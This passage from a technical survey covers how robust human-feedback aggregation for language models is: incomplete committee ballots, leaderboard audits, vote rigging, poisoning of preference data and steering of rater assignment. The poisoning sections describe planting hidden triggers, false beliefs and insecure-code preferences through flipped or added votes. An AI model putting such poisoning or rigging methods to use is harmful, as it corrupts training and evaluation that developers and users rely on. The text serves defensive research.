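| Count them as disapprovals | 30 | 7 | *a* | 23 |
| Assume the same approval rate as among those who saw the answer | 60 | 70 | *b* | 1 |

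The two treatments give different winners and very different radii from the same 60 judgments. Under the second, each person who saw *b* counts as ten raters, so one changed judgment removes ten approvals. If each missing judgment could go either way, *a* might have between 30 and 80 approvals and *b* between 7 and 97, so the data do not determine which should win.

A developer can still check whether a committee provides justified representation however the gaps turn out. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) proves that this question has a fast algorithm for a broad class of incomplete ballots. If any missing entry could be a tick or a blank, the check is simple:

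1. Treat every missing judgment about a committee member as a disapproval.
2. For each outside candidate, treat every missing judgment as an approval.
3. Count the raters who approve that candidate but no committee member. If the number is below *n*/*k* for every outside candidate, the committee provides justified representation in every case.

With ballots that are 95% blank, few committees would pass, because almost anyone might approve an outside candidate.

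Blanks also hide which candidates share supporters. Halpern and colleagues give an example with two seats, where half the participants agree only with comment 1 and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. All three comments have 50% support, but a committee of 2 and 3 includes nothing that the first half agrees with. If no participant votes on more than one of these comments, the data cannot show which two share supporters. A committee of two chosen at random includes comment 1 only two times in three.

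For some committee sizes, a plan fixed in advance needs a number of participants that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. The adaptive algorithm needs far fewer, but it lets early votes affect which comments later participants see, which the paper notes is one reason to prefer a fixed plan. An attacker who votes early might keep later participants from seeing a comment without changing anyone else's ballot.

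In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) tested missing and wrong votes together. They used 100 synthetic elections and 18 Polis discussions, whose missing votes they first had to fill in artificially. Their algorithms aim for a high CC score. The table compares the algorithms' scores in these tests with their scores on complete, correct ballots.

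| Ballots | Score relative to complete, correct ballots |
|---|---|
| Complete, with each answer wrong 10% of the time | 95–97% |
| About 20 comments per person, all answers correct | 85–95% |
| About 20 comments per person, 10% of answers wrong | 70–80% |
| About five sets of 20 comments per person, 10% of answers wrong | 85–95% |

The scores measure how many people the committee serves, so a completely different committee could still score well. The experiment also makes every error independent. Repeating a question corrects independent errors, and Lindeboom and colleagues use this to prove their guarantee for complete but inaccurate ballots. Repetition would not help if a comment's wording misled the same people each time.

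### Near-copies of a candidate

A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions depends partly on how the developer samples and filters responses. Adding versions can change the result even when nobody's preferences change.

Suppose there are three seats and 100 raters, each of whom approves one answer. Answer *x* has 60 supporters, *y* has 25, *z* has 14 and *w* has one. AV, PAV and CC all choose *x*, *y* and *z*, and changing the result takes 13 flips under each rule. Someone then adds two paraphrases of *x*, and the same 60 raters approve both.

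| Rule | Committee before | Committee after |
|---|---|---|
| AV | *x*, *y*, *z* | All three versions of *x* |
| PAV | *x*, *y*, *z* | Two versions of *x*, and *y* |
| CC | *x*, *y*, *z* | One version of *x*, with *y* and *z* |

Under AV, the paraphrases replace two of the three members without any flipped approvals. PAV gives the majority a second seat, as it would if the new answers differed in substance. CC still selects the same three answers, but the three versions of *x* tie for one seat, so the radius falls from 13 to 1.

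The procedure in generative social choice limits this effect because it sets participants aside once they have been assigned a statement. A copy can then win only if enough of the remaining participants like it. A large group may still receive several similar statements. In the abortion trial, three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice.

Near-copies also affect systems that train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. The usual method in effect ranks responses by Borda score, so adding an alternative can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose 55% of raters prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* ranks first. Someone then adds a clumsier copy of *b*, which everyone ranks just below *b*. *a* is still preferred to each alternative by 55% of raters, but *b* now ranks first with an average of 72.5%, because all raters prefer it to its copy.

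Freedman uses instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer does not change which answer wins. A developer using another rule can merge copies before the vote, which is easy if they are identical. Near-copies are harder to merge, since two long answers that differ only by the word "not" can have opposite meanings.

### A panel that comes close to an election

The voting model fits well when a developer recruits a panel, checks that each account belongs to one real person, fixes a short list of candidates and asks everyone to judge all of them. Fish and colleagues did most of this when they evaluated their slate. They recruited 100 new people, who each rated all ten statements from two competing slates. Counting a rating of 5 or 6 as approval would give a complete approval profile. There are only 252 possible committees of five statements, so a computer could find the exact radius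 under AV, CC or PAV.

The same survey directly measures how far the slate was from failing its standard of representation. No statement in the competing slate gave more than five people a shared complaint, and a violation required 20. If each person stayed matched to the same statement, at least 15 more people would have had to change their ratings to create a violation. A statement outside the list of ten might have attracted a larger group.

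Converting ratings to approvals loses some information. Moving a rating from 4 to 5 and moving it from 0 to 6 each count as one flip, although the second change is harder to explain as a slip. The panel's shared instructions can still cause correlated errors.

Complete ballots are practical only for short lists. If 100 people each judge ten statements, they make 1,000 judgments. The data from the Taiwanese ride-sharing discussion cover 1,921 participants and 197 comments. Complete ballots would have required about 378,000 judgments, roughly 18 times as many as the participants made.

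A developer could have a language model write many candidate statements, shortlist some of them and hold a complete vote on the shortlist. Fish and colleagues propose a related check for high-stakes uses, in which participants vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed an unrepresented group. The radius could measure how secure this final vote is, but an attacker could keep a statement off the shortlist without flipping any votes.

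## Audits of how few human comparisons change a top-ranked set

The closest thing to a robustness radius for real human feedback comes from public leaderboards of language models. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks models using votes from users, who each enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Researchers have counted how few votes would have to be removed or changed for a different model to come first or enter the top *k*. The top *k* models correspond to a committee, but each vote compares two candidates instead of approving one.

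### How one vote moves the scores

These leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the usual way to fit a reward model to comparisons. It gives each language model *i* a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 means a 55% chance. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

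To find the two most important votes among 57,477 by trial and error, an auditor would have to refit the scores about 1.65 billion times. Influence scores avoid this by estimating the effect of each vote from a single fit. For a vote between two models, let *p* be the fitted probability that the first one wins, and let *y* be 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Let *x* be a list with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The matrix *H* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)*xx*ᵀ over all votes, and measures how firmly the data pin down the scores. The scores then change by approximately:

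- −(*y* − *p*)*H*⁻¹*x* if the auditor drops the vote
- (*y* − *p*)*H*⁻¹*x* if the auditor adds such a vote
- (1 − 2*y*)*H*⁻¹*x* if the auditor flips it

The factor *y* − *p* measures how surprising the vote was. Dropping an expected win changes the scores little, while dropping a major upset changes them nearly as much as flipping it. Between evenly matched models, flipping a vote changes the scores twice as much as dropping it. The matrix *H*⁻¹ spreads the effect to other models. If *a* loses to *c*, *c*'s score rises, and so do the scores of models that have beaten *c*.

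Suppose there are only two models, and *a* has won 55 of 100 votes against *b*. Its lead is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, and *H* reduces to 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75. Dropping one of *a*'s wins should cut the lead by 0.45/24.75, or 0.018, and flipping one should cut it by 1/24.75, or 0.040. By these estimates, a tie takes about 11 drops or five flips. The exact numbers are ten and five.

An audit program picks one model inside the top *k* and one outside, selects the votes that most influence the gap between their scores, and refits the scores without those votes. The refit confirms that any reported set changes the ranking when removed. But the program can miss a smaller set, for example when several votes have a large influence together but not individually. Its count is therefore an upper bound on the minimum number of votes whose removal changes the ranking, and that minimum is hard to find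 exactly.

### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) reports that removing two votes changes the top model in a public Chatbot Arena dataset. In those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 22nd and 45th. Without these losses, it overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same system.

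One of the two users asked how to package Python code and preferred an answer that was cut off. The other asked for C++ projects and preferred a list of general AI applications. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, and it rated the rejected answer clearly better both times. The order of the top two models therefore depended on two votes that most users would probably not have cast.

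The count is so low because the leader had a close rival. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-place model, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-place models, they had to drop 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes.

Changing the top three required dropping 29 comparisons, while changing the top five required dropping three. Dropping one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. The number depends on how close the models on either side of the cut-off are, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with the size of the set.

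Random removals are much less disruptive. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. In the eight other datasets they tested, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

### Drops and flips in seven datasets

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added and flipped votes. The table gives the number of changes each search needed to replace the top-ranked model, team or player. Arena 55k is the Chatbot Arena dataset described above. MT-Bench contains votes by 58 experts, mostly graduate students, on carefully written questions.

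| Dataset | Comparisons | Flips (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Drops (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Drops (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 55k | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena with language-model judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | 92 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | 18 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 17 |
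| ATP tennis | 278 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The two teams' drop counts agree on three datasets and differ on four, with a tenfold difference on WebDev Arena. Neither paper explains the differences. The search method is a more likely reason than the treatment of ties, since both teams count a decisive vote as two wins and a tie as one win for each side. Both programs choose votes greedily from estimates, so either can select a larger set than necessary. If both teams fitted the same scores, the larger count in each differing pair is not the minimum.

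How the data are prepared can also change the count. An earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues discarded ties, and changing the leader then required dropping nine of 39,716 votes. GPT-4-0125-preview led in that version, so the treatment of ties alone seems to decide which of the two GPT-4 models comes first.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found the top three on Arena 55k the hardest set to change, while several larger sets took only a few changes. Across the whole ranking, 30 well-chosen flips reversed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs, while 30 random changes had almost no effect.

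### Allowing for sampling uncertainty

A tiny change will swap two models that are practically tied, so the swap means little. Both teams therefore tried stricter tests. LMArena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues found that dropping 29 comparisons changes which models share first place on Chatbot Arena, compared with two for the ordinary ranking.

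Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the newcomer's 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above that of the model it displaces, which took about 13 times as many changes on average. It took 12 flips instead of one, or 19 drops instead of two, at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena 55k, and 33 flips instead of seven between second and third place on MT-Bench. In each dataset, they tested the boundary where such a change looked easiest, so other boundaries would probably need more.

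This stricter count measures how hard it is to give the newcomer a clear lead, not how well the data supported the original order. Even if two models were exactly tied, it would take many flips to put one clearly ahead.

Both papers stress that changing less than 1% of the data can be enough, but that is also true of leads that most statisticians would accept. When two models are compared in *N* votes, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about √*N*/2, so a lead of two standard deviations disappears after √*N* flips. That is 240 flips (0.4% of the data) for 57,477 votes and 58 flips (1.7%) for 3,355 votes. Some of MT-Bench's apparent advantage may therefore come from its small size, although Huang and colleagues credit its expert raters and better questions.

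Real leaderboards spread their votes over many models, so this calculation is only a guide. But even if only 1,000 votes affected the comparison between the top two models in Arena 55k, a margin of three flips would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, which suggests that the data cannot separate them.

Huang and colleagues note that the usual method for computing confidence intervals assumes independent votes, but one person may vote many times and similar people may choose similar prompts. Correlated errors make the true uncertainty larger than the published interval.

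### Manipulating a leaderboard

Rigging a live leaderboard takes far more votes than the number found in audits. An auditor can choose any of the recorded votes, but an attacker has to vote on whatever pairs the platform offers and cannot change or remove other people's votes.

Early strategies for rigging Chatbot Arena voted for a target model whenever it appeared, which was in only about one pair in a hundred because the platform had more than 190 models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model by one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. The paper's method also votes on pairs without the target, choosing whichever vote most helps the target against its rivals. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve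 a model's rank. The method raised one small model by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models.

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Casts votes that help the target, including votes on other models | 20 places |
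| Strategic nomination | Enters up to ten copies of a model that makes the target look better | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks questions that the target answers unusually well | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Enters the copies, then asks the questions | 45 places |

For voting and prompting, the attacker could add up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the data. Raising a model two or three places by voting often took votes equal to less than 2% of the data. Voting for the target whenever it appeared, and otherwise for the weaker model, worked nearly as well as recalculating the scores before each vote. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to dataset size. On LMArena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

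The rule works only if the attacker can recognise the anonymous models. Fleisig and colleagues identified most of the open-weight models they tried with more than 80% precision. Precision for proprietary models was about 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Nomination adds copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rival, exploiting the near-copy effect in Borda scores. In one case, this moved a model from 19th place to fourth. Rankings can also change when a platform retires a model. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from Arena 55k, along with its 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank.

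Prompting can work even if every voter is honest. Reka Core, a model ranked 33rd overall, did unusually well in Hungarian, and adding copies of real Hungarian votes raised it to 18th. Neither prompting nor nomination flips a vote, so a large flip count does not show resistance to either.

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence for each kind of manipulation:

- **Against nomination**, give more weight to wins by models that do well head-to-head. The best version they tested cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.
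- **Against prompting**, group similar prompts and give each group equal weight.
- **Against strategic voting**, verify accounts, look for users whose votes always help the same model, and stop people from viewing many pairs without voting.

They tested only the first. Equal weighting is risky because a few votes in a rarely used language could matter as much as thousands in English.

### The cost of a changed ranking

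A flip count is more useful when the developer also reports how uncertain the original order was and how many raters would disagree with the new one. In the analysis without ties, the top model on Chatbot Arena won 55% of its direct votes against the runner-up. If the two swapped places, 45% of users with a preference would still favor the new leader. On MT-Bench the leader won 63%, so a swap would go against more people's judgment. It would also take many more flips.

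Averages like these can hide a loss to one group. Two models may be tied overall while one is the only good option for speakers of a particular language. Most leaderboards don't measure such losses, although some newer designs try to represent groups of users. For a representative committee, a better measure of harm is the number of raters who lose their only approved member. In the earlier example with 12 raters, that number was zero under CC and three under PAV, although both rules had a radius of 1.

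If a change would take few flips and make little difference to raters, the developer can report a tie and choose either candidate. If it would take few flips but leave a group unrepresented, the developer should collect more judgments about that seat before settling the committee. The developer should also check how many people cast the decisive votes, because these audits count votes and one account may have cast several of them.

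## Experiments that corrupt feedback or steer its collection

A changed vote on a leaderboard can only move models up or down the ranking, but when developers train a model on such votes, it can also affect the model's answers to questions that no rater judged. To measure this effect, researchers corrupt part of a preference dataset, train a model on it, and compare the result with a model trained on the original data. Most of them use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's choices between two responses, without a separate reward model. As in the leaderboard audits, a flip reverses one choice, so the rejected response counts as the preferred one.

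### What attackers achieved with small budgets

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr published one of the first studies of poisoned human feedback, which examined hidden triggers, phrases that make the trained model misbehave when they appear in a prompt. That year, Wang and colleagues also presented RLHFPoison, an attack that makes a model's answers longer. Fu, Sharma and colleagues then ran the same attacks on 22 models in *PoisonBench* (2024). Their attacker can edit a small part of the dataset, including the responses, and the damage appears only when a prompt contains the trigger.

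Later studies give the attacker less access. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who knows the whole dataset but can only change labels. They start from RLHFPoison, which flipped 5% of the labels, and look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers.

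| Attacker's aim | Data changed | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a name (Fu and colleagues) | 3% of pairs | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Lower the quality of answers (Fu and colleagues) | 5% of pairs | Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, honesty scores by 0.2 to 12 |
| Lengthen answers (Kusaka and colleagues) | 3.5–4.6% of labels | Answers became 27% to 127% longer |
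| Spread a false claim about an invented animal (Hillel and colleagues) | 200 of 2,000 examples | The model chose the claim in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5% |
| Spread false financial news (Hillel and colleagues) | 200 of 2,000 examples | The model chose the false news in 81% of tests, up from 34% |
| Encourage insecure code (Hillel and colleagues) | 200 of 2,000 examples | 60% of answers to open coding tasks contained the flaw |

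The user in the last three rows had less success with open questions about facts, which offer no list of options. With as many as 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Those experiments used a training method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Under DPO, the reported effect on claims about the animal was much smaller, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

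Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who monitored only overall quality would probably miss the attack. Hillel and colleagues ran their main tests on a small open model with seven billion parameters, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

### Equal numbers of changes, unequal damage

The number of altered pairs predicted the damage poorly. In PoisonBench, altering 3% of the pairs raised one model's mentions of Starbucks by 95 percentage points, but altering the same share raised its mentions of Tesla by only 4 points. Larger models were more vulnerable in one model family but less vulnerable in another.

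For a given name, each model mentioned it more often as the poisoned share of the data grew, though not in proportion. Fu and colleagues fitted curves of the form log *f* = *ar* + *b*, where *f* is the frequency of mentions and *r* is the poisoned share. By these curves, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied mentions of Tesla by about 2.6 in Phi-2 and by 4.2 in Llama-3-8b.

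A cleaner comparison keeps the number of flips fixed and changes only which choices are flipped. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, reversed 48,000 of 160,000 choices drawn from Reddit discussions. They picked the choices at random in one version and picked the pairs with the greatest potential impact in another. In their simple models, these are the pairs whose two responses differ most in their numerical features, because reversing a choice between two nearly identical responses hardly affects training.

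The table gives the divergence between the resulting model's preferences and those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original data. Zero means the preferences are the same.

| Training method | No flips | 48,000 random flips | 48,000 flips on the highest-impact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 |
| Remove the 48,000 highest-impact pairs | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
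| Give those pairs less weight | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 |

Under ordinary DPO, the deliberately chosen flips did almost four times as much damage as the random ones. The 30% budget is a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The models adjust 384 weights on fixed features, whereas a full language model also learns its features.

The same team had already explained why the choice of pairs matters. In these simple models, each flip pushes training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and the attacker needs the pushes to add up to some total *G*. Let *B* be the largest push from any flip, and let μ be the greatest similarity between the directions of any two, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove that *K* flips cannot reach the target exactly if

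*G* > *B*√(*K*[1 + (*K* − 1)μ]).

The bracketed expression has the same form as the design effect for correlated errors. If *B* is 1, 100 flips can push by at most 10 when their directions are unrelated, 46 when μ is 0.2, and 100 when every flip pushes the same way. Like a committee's lead over its runner-up, this formula gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs. This bound depends on the data and the attacker's target as well as the budget.

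In one test, Yang and colleagues set a target that an attacker could reach by flipping seven of 50 comparisons. After those flips, the trained model was about 19 times closer to that target than to the model trained on the original choices.

Different sets of flips can also have the same effect. A reward model with fixed features depends on the labels only through a limited number of weighted sums, so in a large dataset many sets of flips produce the same sums. Kusaka and colleagues used this to reduce the number of flips in RLHFPoison's attack by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and by 8% to 13% on one of 73,907 pairs. They got no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs.

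The effect on the fully trained language models did not closely follow the number of flips. On the middle-sized dataset, the largest model's answers became 37% longer after the reduced attack and 25% longer after the original one. On the largest dataset, another model's answers became 27% longer after the reduced attack and 55% longer after the original one.

### Whether honest feedback dilutes the poison

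Hillel and colleagues used the false financial news to test whether a large volume of honest feedback would outweigh a few malicious votes. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and does not counteract them.

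They also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports that the number of malicious examples an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. The study concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text before it is trained on preferences, so the result may not carry over to human feedback.

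By contrast, according to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds misleading comparisons to a preference dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's original size. The attackers' goals may explain much of the difference. Nika's attacker wants the whole model to match a chosen target, and honest data on every subject works against that, whereas few honest users are likely to vote on a false claim about an invented animal.

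Hillel's attacker adds new judgments, as vote riggers do on leaderboards, so the robustness radius doesn't cover this attack. One account could supply all the votes, so limiting how many ratings each account contributes would make the attack harder, at least until the attacker opened more accounts. In a committee election, new accounts could also form a group large enough to claim a seat.

### Defences suited to one attack

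The main experiments on cost-minimised flipping and on user votes include no defences, but the other studies do. The trimming method in the earlier table removes the highest-impact pairs, whether or not the attacker flipped them. When the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs, trimming removed every flipped pair. The remaining divergence of 0.018 came from discarding 30% of the data, and it was the same when no pairs had been flipped. Trimming barely helped against random flips, because about 70% of the flipped pairs stayed in the dataset.

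Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that chose its 48,000 flips to move the model toward a particular target. Without a defence, the learned weights ended up 30.7 units from those of the clean model. Trimming increased this distance slightly, to 32.3, while adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model reduced it to 21.2. But against random flips, trimming with the same penalty more than doubled the divergence, from 0.041 to 0.092.

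A developer therefore needs some idea of the likely attack before choosing a defence. The size of the attack matters too. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the choices, but with smaller attacks the defence could do more harm than the flips.

On one dataset in PoisonBench's comparison of training methods, poisoning lowered the targeted quality score by an average of 30 points under DPO and 23 points under IPO, a variant that limits overfitting. However, the IPO model also changed more on prompts without the trigger. The average drop was 29 points under rDPO, another variant, which corrects for random label noise and so helps little against errors chosen by an attacker.

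### Steering a model with truthful judgments

A person who controls the collection of feedback can influence a model without changing any judgments. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, study a collector who decides which people judge which items. Everyone answers truthfully, and under every assignment each person has the same workload and each item has the same number of judges.

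Suppose Alice tends to call health advice unsafe, and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob judges a health answer, both answers may pass. If they swap answers, they are more likely to label both unsafe. An audit that counted only how many judgments each person gave would find no difference.

The researchers tested this on DICES, a dataset in which people judge whether an AI assistant's responses are safe. In each of two tests on a smaller version of the data, 104 people judged three of 104 responses each. DICES already contains their judgments of all the responses, so the researchers could simulate any assignment:

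1. The collector uses each person's past judgments to predict how they would judge the new responses.
2. The collector chooses the assignment with the most predicted unsafe labels, keeping workloads, panel sizes and the demographic mix of each panel fixed.
3. The researchers reveal only the judgments that this assignment calls for.
4. They train one shared model on the average judgment of each response, and test it on responses from outside the training data.

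Liu and colleagues compared this model with models trained on six neutral assignments, which obeyed the same limits but ignored past judgments. The last column of the table gives the number of flips needed to make the labels from a neutral assignment equivalent to the collector's as training data. They calculated this number from two other neutral assignments, so it has two values.

| Test | Judgments used | Change in responses flagged unsafe, in percentage points | 95% interval | Equivalent flips |
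|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 | 94 or 95 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 | 84 or 73 |
| Larger dataset, 144 responses | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 | 77 or 80 |
| Larger dataset, 432 responses | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 | 252 or 284 |

Nobody flipped a judgment in any of these tests. To produce the same training data as in the first, an attacker would have had to falsify about 30% of the labels. The second test's data would have taken a similar number of flips, but the effect in the first was more than twelve times as large, so the flip count did not predict the influence on the trained model here either.

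The last test compared the same collector with the two original neutral assignments. The estimate was −5.5 points, with an interval from −17.0 to 3.6, which includes zero. Models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions in this test, so the choice of judges affected decisions even when nobody was steering it.

The second dataset contains ratings by 48 people of how hazardous they found short road videos. Each simulated assignment used three ratings for each of 288 videos. A collector who aimed for higher ratings raised the trained model's average score by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale (interval 2.4 to 4.9), and one who aimed for lower ratings reduced it by 3.5 points (interval 2.6 to 4.4). The share of videos that the model rated above the midpoint rose by 12 percentage points in the first case and fell by 9 in the second.

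The upward steering also raised the model's mean squared error to 0.048, compared with 0.042 for the neutral models and 0.050 for a rule that gives every video the average past rating. The downward steering raised the error only slightly, so a developer who monitored accuracy might not notice the steering.

### What the collector needs to know

Two controls on the road videos show which information gave the collector this influence. In one, the collector predicted each person's ratings from someone else's history. Using each person's own history instead raised scores by 4.8 points when the collector aimed for high scores and lowered them by 4.2 points when it aimed for low ones.

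The other control kept each person's history but scrambled which past rating belonged to which video. The gap between the models steered up and down fell from 7.0 points to about zero (−0.2, with an interval from −1.0 to 0.4). The collector therefore gains from knowing which kinds of video each person rates more severely, not just how severely they rate in general. Everyone's workload is fixed, so a generally severe judge adds about the same amount to the total wherever the collector sends them.

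The collector had more influence when it could link more past ratings to each person. The gap between the right histories and the wrong ones was 2.3 points with 16 ratings, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. With 16, Liu and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the two. A platform that keeps long records of its raters therefore has more power to steer them than one that recruits a new panel each time.

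### Limiting the collector's choice

The most effective rule the researchers tested fixes half the assignments in advance, without using anyone's judgments, and lets the collector choose the rest. It reduced the gap on the road videos from 7.0 points to 2.8. With a different image model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5. All 864 ratings still entered the training data, so the rule did not reduce participation.

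A second rule sorted the videos into four groups by visual similarity and fixed how many videos from each group a person would rate. The gap was 5.0 points under this rule and 6.5 under a control rule whose groups were the same sizes but mixed different kinds of video. On DICES, similar quotas did not clearly reduce the gap. In one of the two splits, they widened the gap in unsafe flags by 24 percentage points compared with the control rules, probably because the groups did not match the subjects people disagreed about.

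A developer can also correct the scores after training, using separate judgments that the collector did not choose. On the road videos, correcting the average and spread of each model's scores left changes in the share of videos above the midpoint that were too small to distinguish from zero. Correcting only the average left changes of about 6 percentage points upward and 4 downward.

### Changing judgments and changing who gives them

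Liu and colleagues also compare the number of flips needed to change majorities with the number of new person-to-item assignments needed to do the same. They solved 120 such problems on DICES. In 29 of them, no permitted assignment of truthful judges could produce the desired majorities. In four, the original assignment already produced them. In the other 87, the collector needed between one and two new assignments for every flip.

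For some populations, a collector who chooses which people judge which pairs can reverse the whole ranking. One of the paper's theorems covers 27 people who each rank three options, *x*, *y* and *z*. If everyone compares every pair, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *x* beats *z*, each time by 15 votes to 12. Now suppose each person compares only one pair, with nine people on each. A collector who knows the rankings can assign people to pairs so that all three results reverse by six votes to three. Option *z* then comes first instead of last, although all 27 people voted truthfully.

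That collector knows everyone's opinions in advance, while the one in the training experiments had to predict them. The experiments also train one shared model and elect no committee, so they don't show how often a collector could change a representative set of outputs. A collector can do so when approval ballots are incomplete. Suppose 40 raters choose between two answers for one seat, and 20 would approve both while the other 20 would approve neither. If everyone judges both answers, the answers tie with 20 approvals each.

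If each rater judges only one answer, a collector can send the 20 lenient raters to *a* and the 20 strict ones to *b*, so that *a* wins by 20 approvals to none. General leniency didn't help raise the total on the road videos, but it can decide a contest between two candidates. Under AV, the collected ballots have a radius of 20 flips, the largest possible with panels of this size, even though complete ballots would produce a tie. Asking every rater about both answers would take 80 judgments instead of 40, but the collector could no longer choose who judges which answer.

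## What a coordinated group can always obtain

If every rater judges every candidate, nobody can manipulate the result by choosing which raters judge which candidates, but a group of raters can still agree in advance how to vote. Under any rule that satisfies justified representation (JR), a large enough group can guarantee itself a committee seat this way, however everyone else votes.

### The seat that JR guarantees

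If at least *n*/*k* raters approve only *x*, JR requires at least one of them to have an approved committee member. That member can only be *x*, so *x* gets a seat. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) uses this guarantee as its minimal definition of proportionality.

An attacker who takes over existing accounts therefore needs *n*/*k* of them. An attacker who adds *f* new accounts to *n* honest raters also raises the threshold, and needs

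*f* ≥ (*n* + *f*)/*k*, which is the same as *f* ≥ *n*/(*k* − 1).

The table applies this to 100 raters.

| Seats | Existing accounts that guarantee a seat | New accounts that guarantee a seat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 |

A larger committee guarantees representation to smaller minorities, including smaller groups of attackers. Each seat is then a smaller share of the committee, but if the system shows users every member, they will still see a harmful one.

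Rules that satisfy extended justified representation, such as PAV, guarantee larger groups more seats. A group that approves the same ℓ candidates and nobody else is guaranteed all ℓ seats if it has ℓ*n*/*k* existing accounts or ℓ*n*/(*k* − ℓ) new ones. With 100 honest raters and five seats, an attacker would need to hijack 60 of the raters' accounts or add 150 new ones to be guaranteed three seats.

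JR alone guarantees such a group only one seat, but the group can gain more by splitting its votes. Suppose 40 of 100 raters want both *x* and *y* on a committee of five. If all 40 approve both, one seat is enough to satisfy JR. If 20 approve only *x* and the other 20 approve only *y*, JR requires electing both. For this reason, Cevallos and Stewart (2020) prefer proportional justified representation (PJR) in *A verifiably secure and proportional committee election rule*. PJR entitles a united group to seats in proportion to its size, so the group gains nothing by dividing its votes among several identities.

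### Why the ballots cannot reveal an attack

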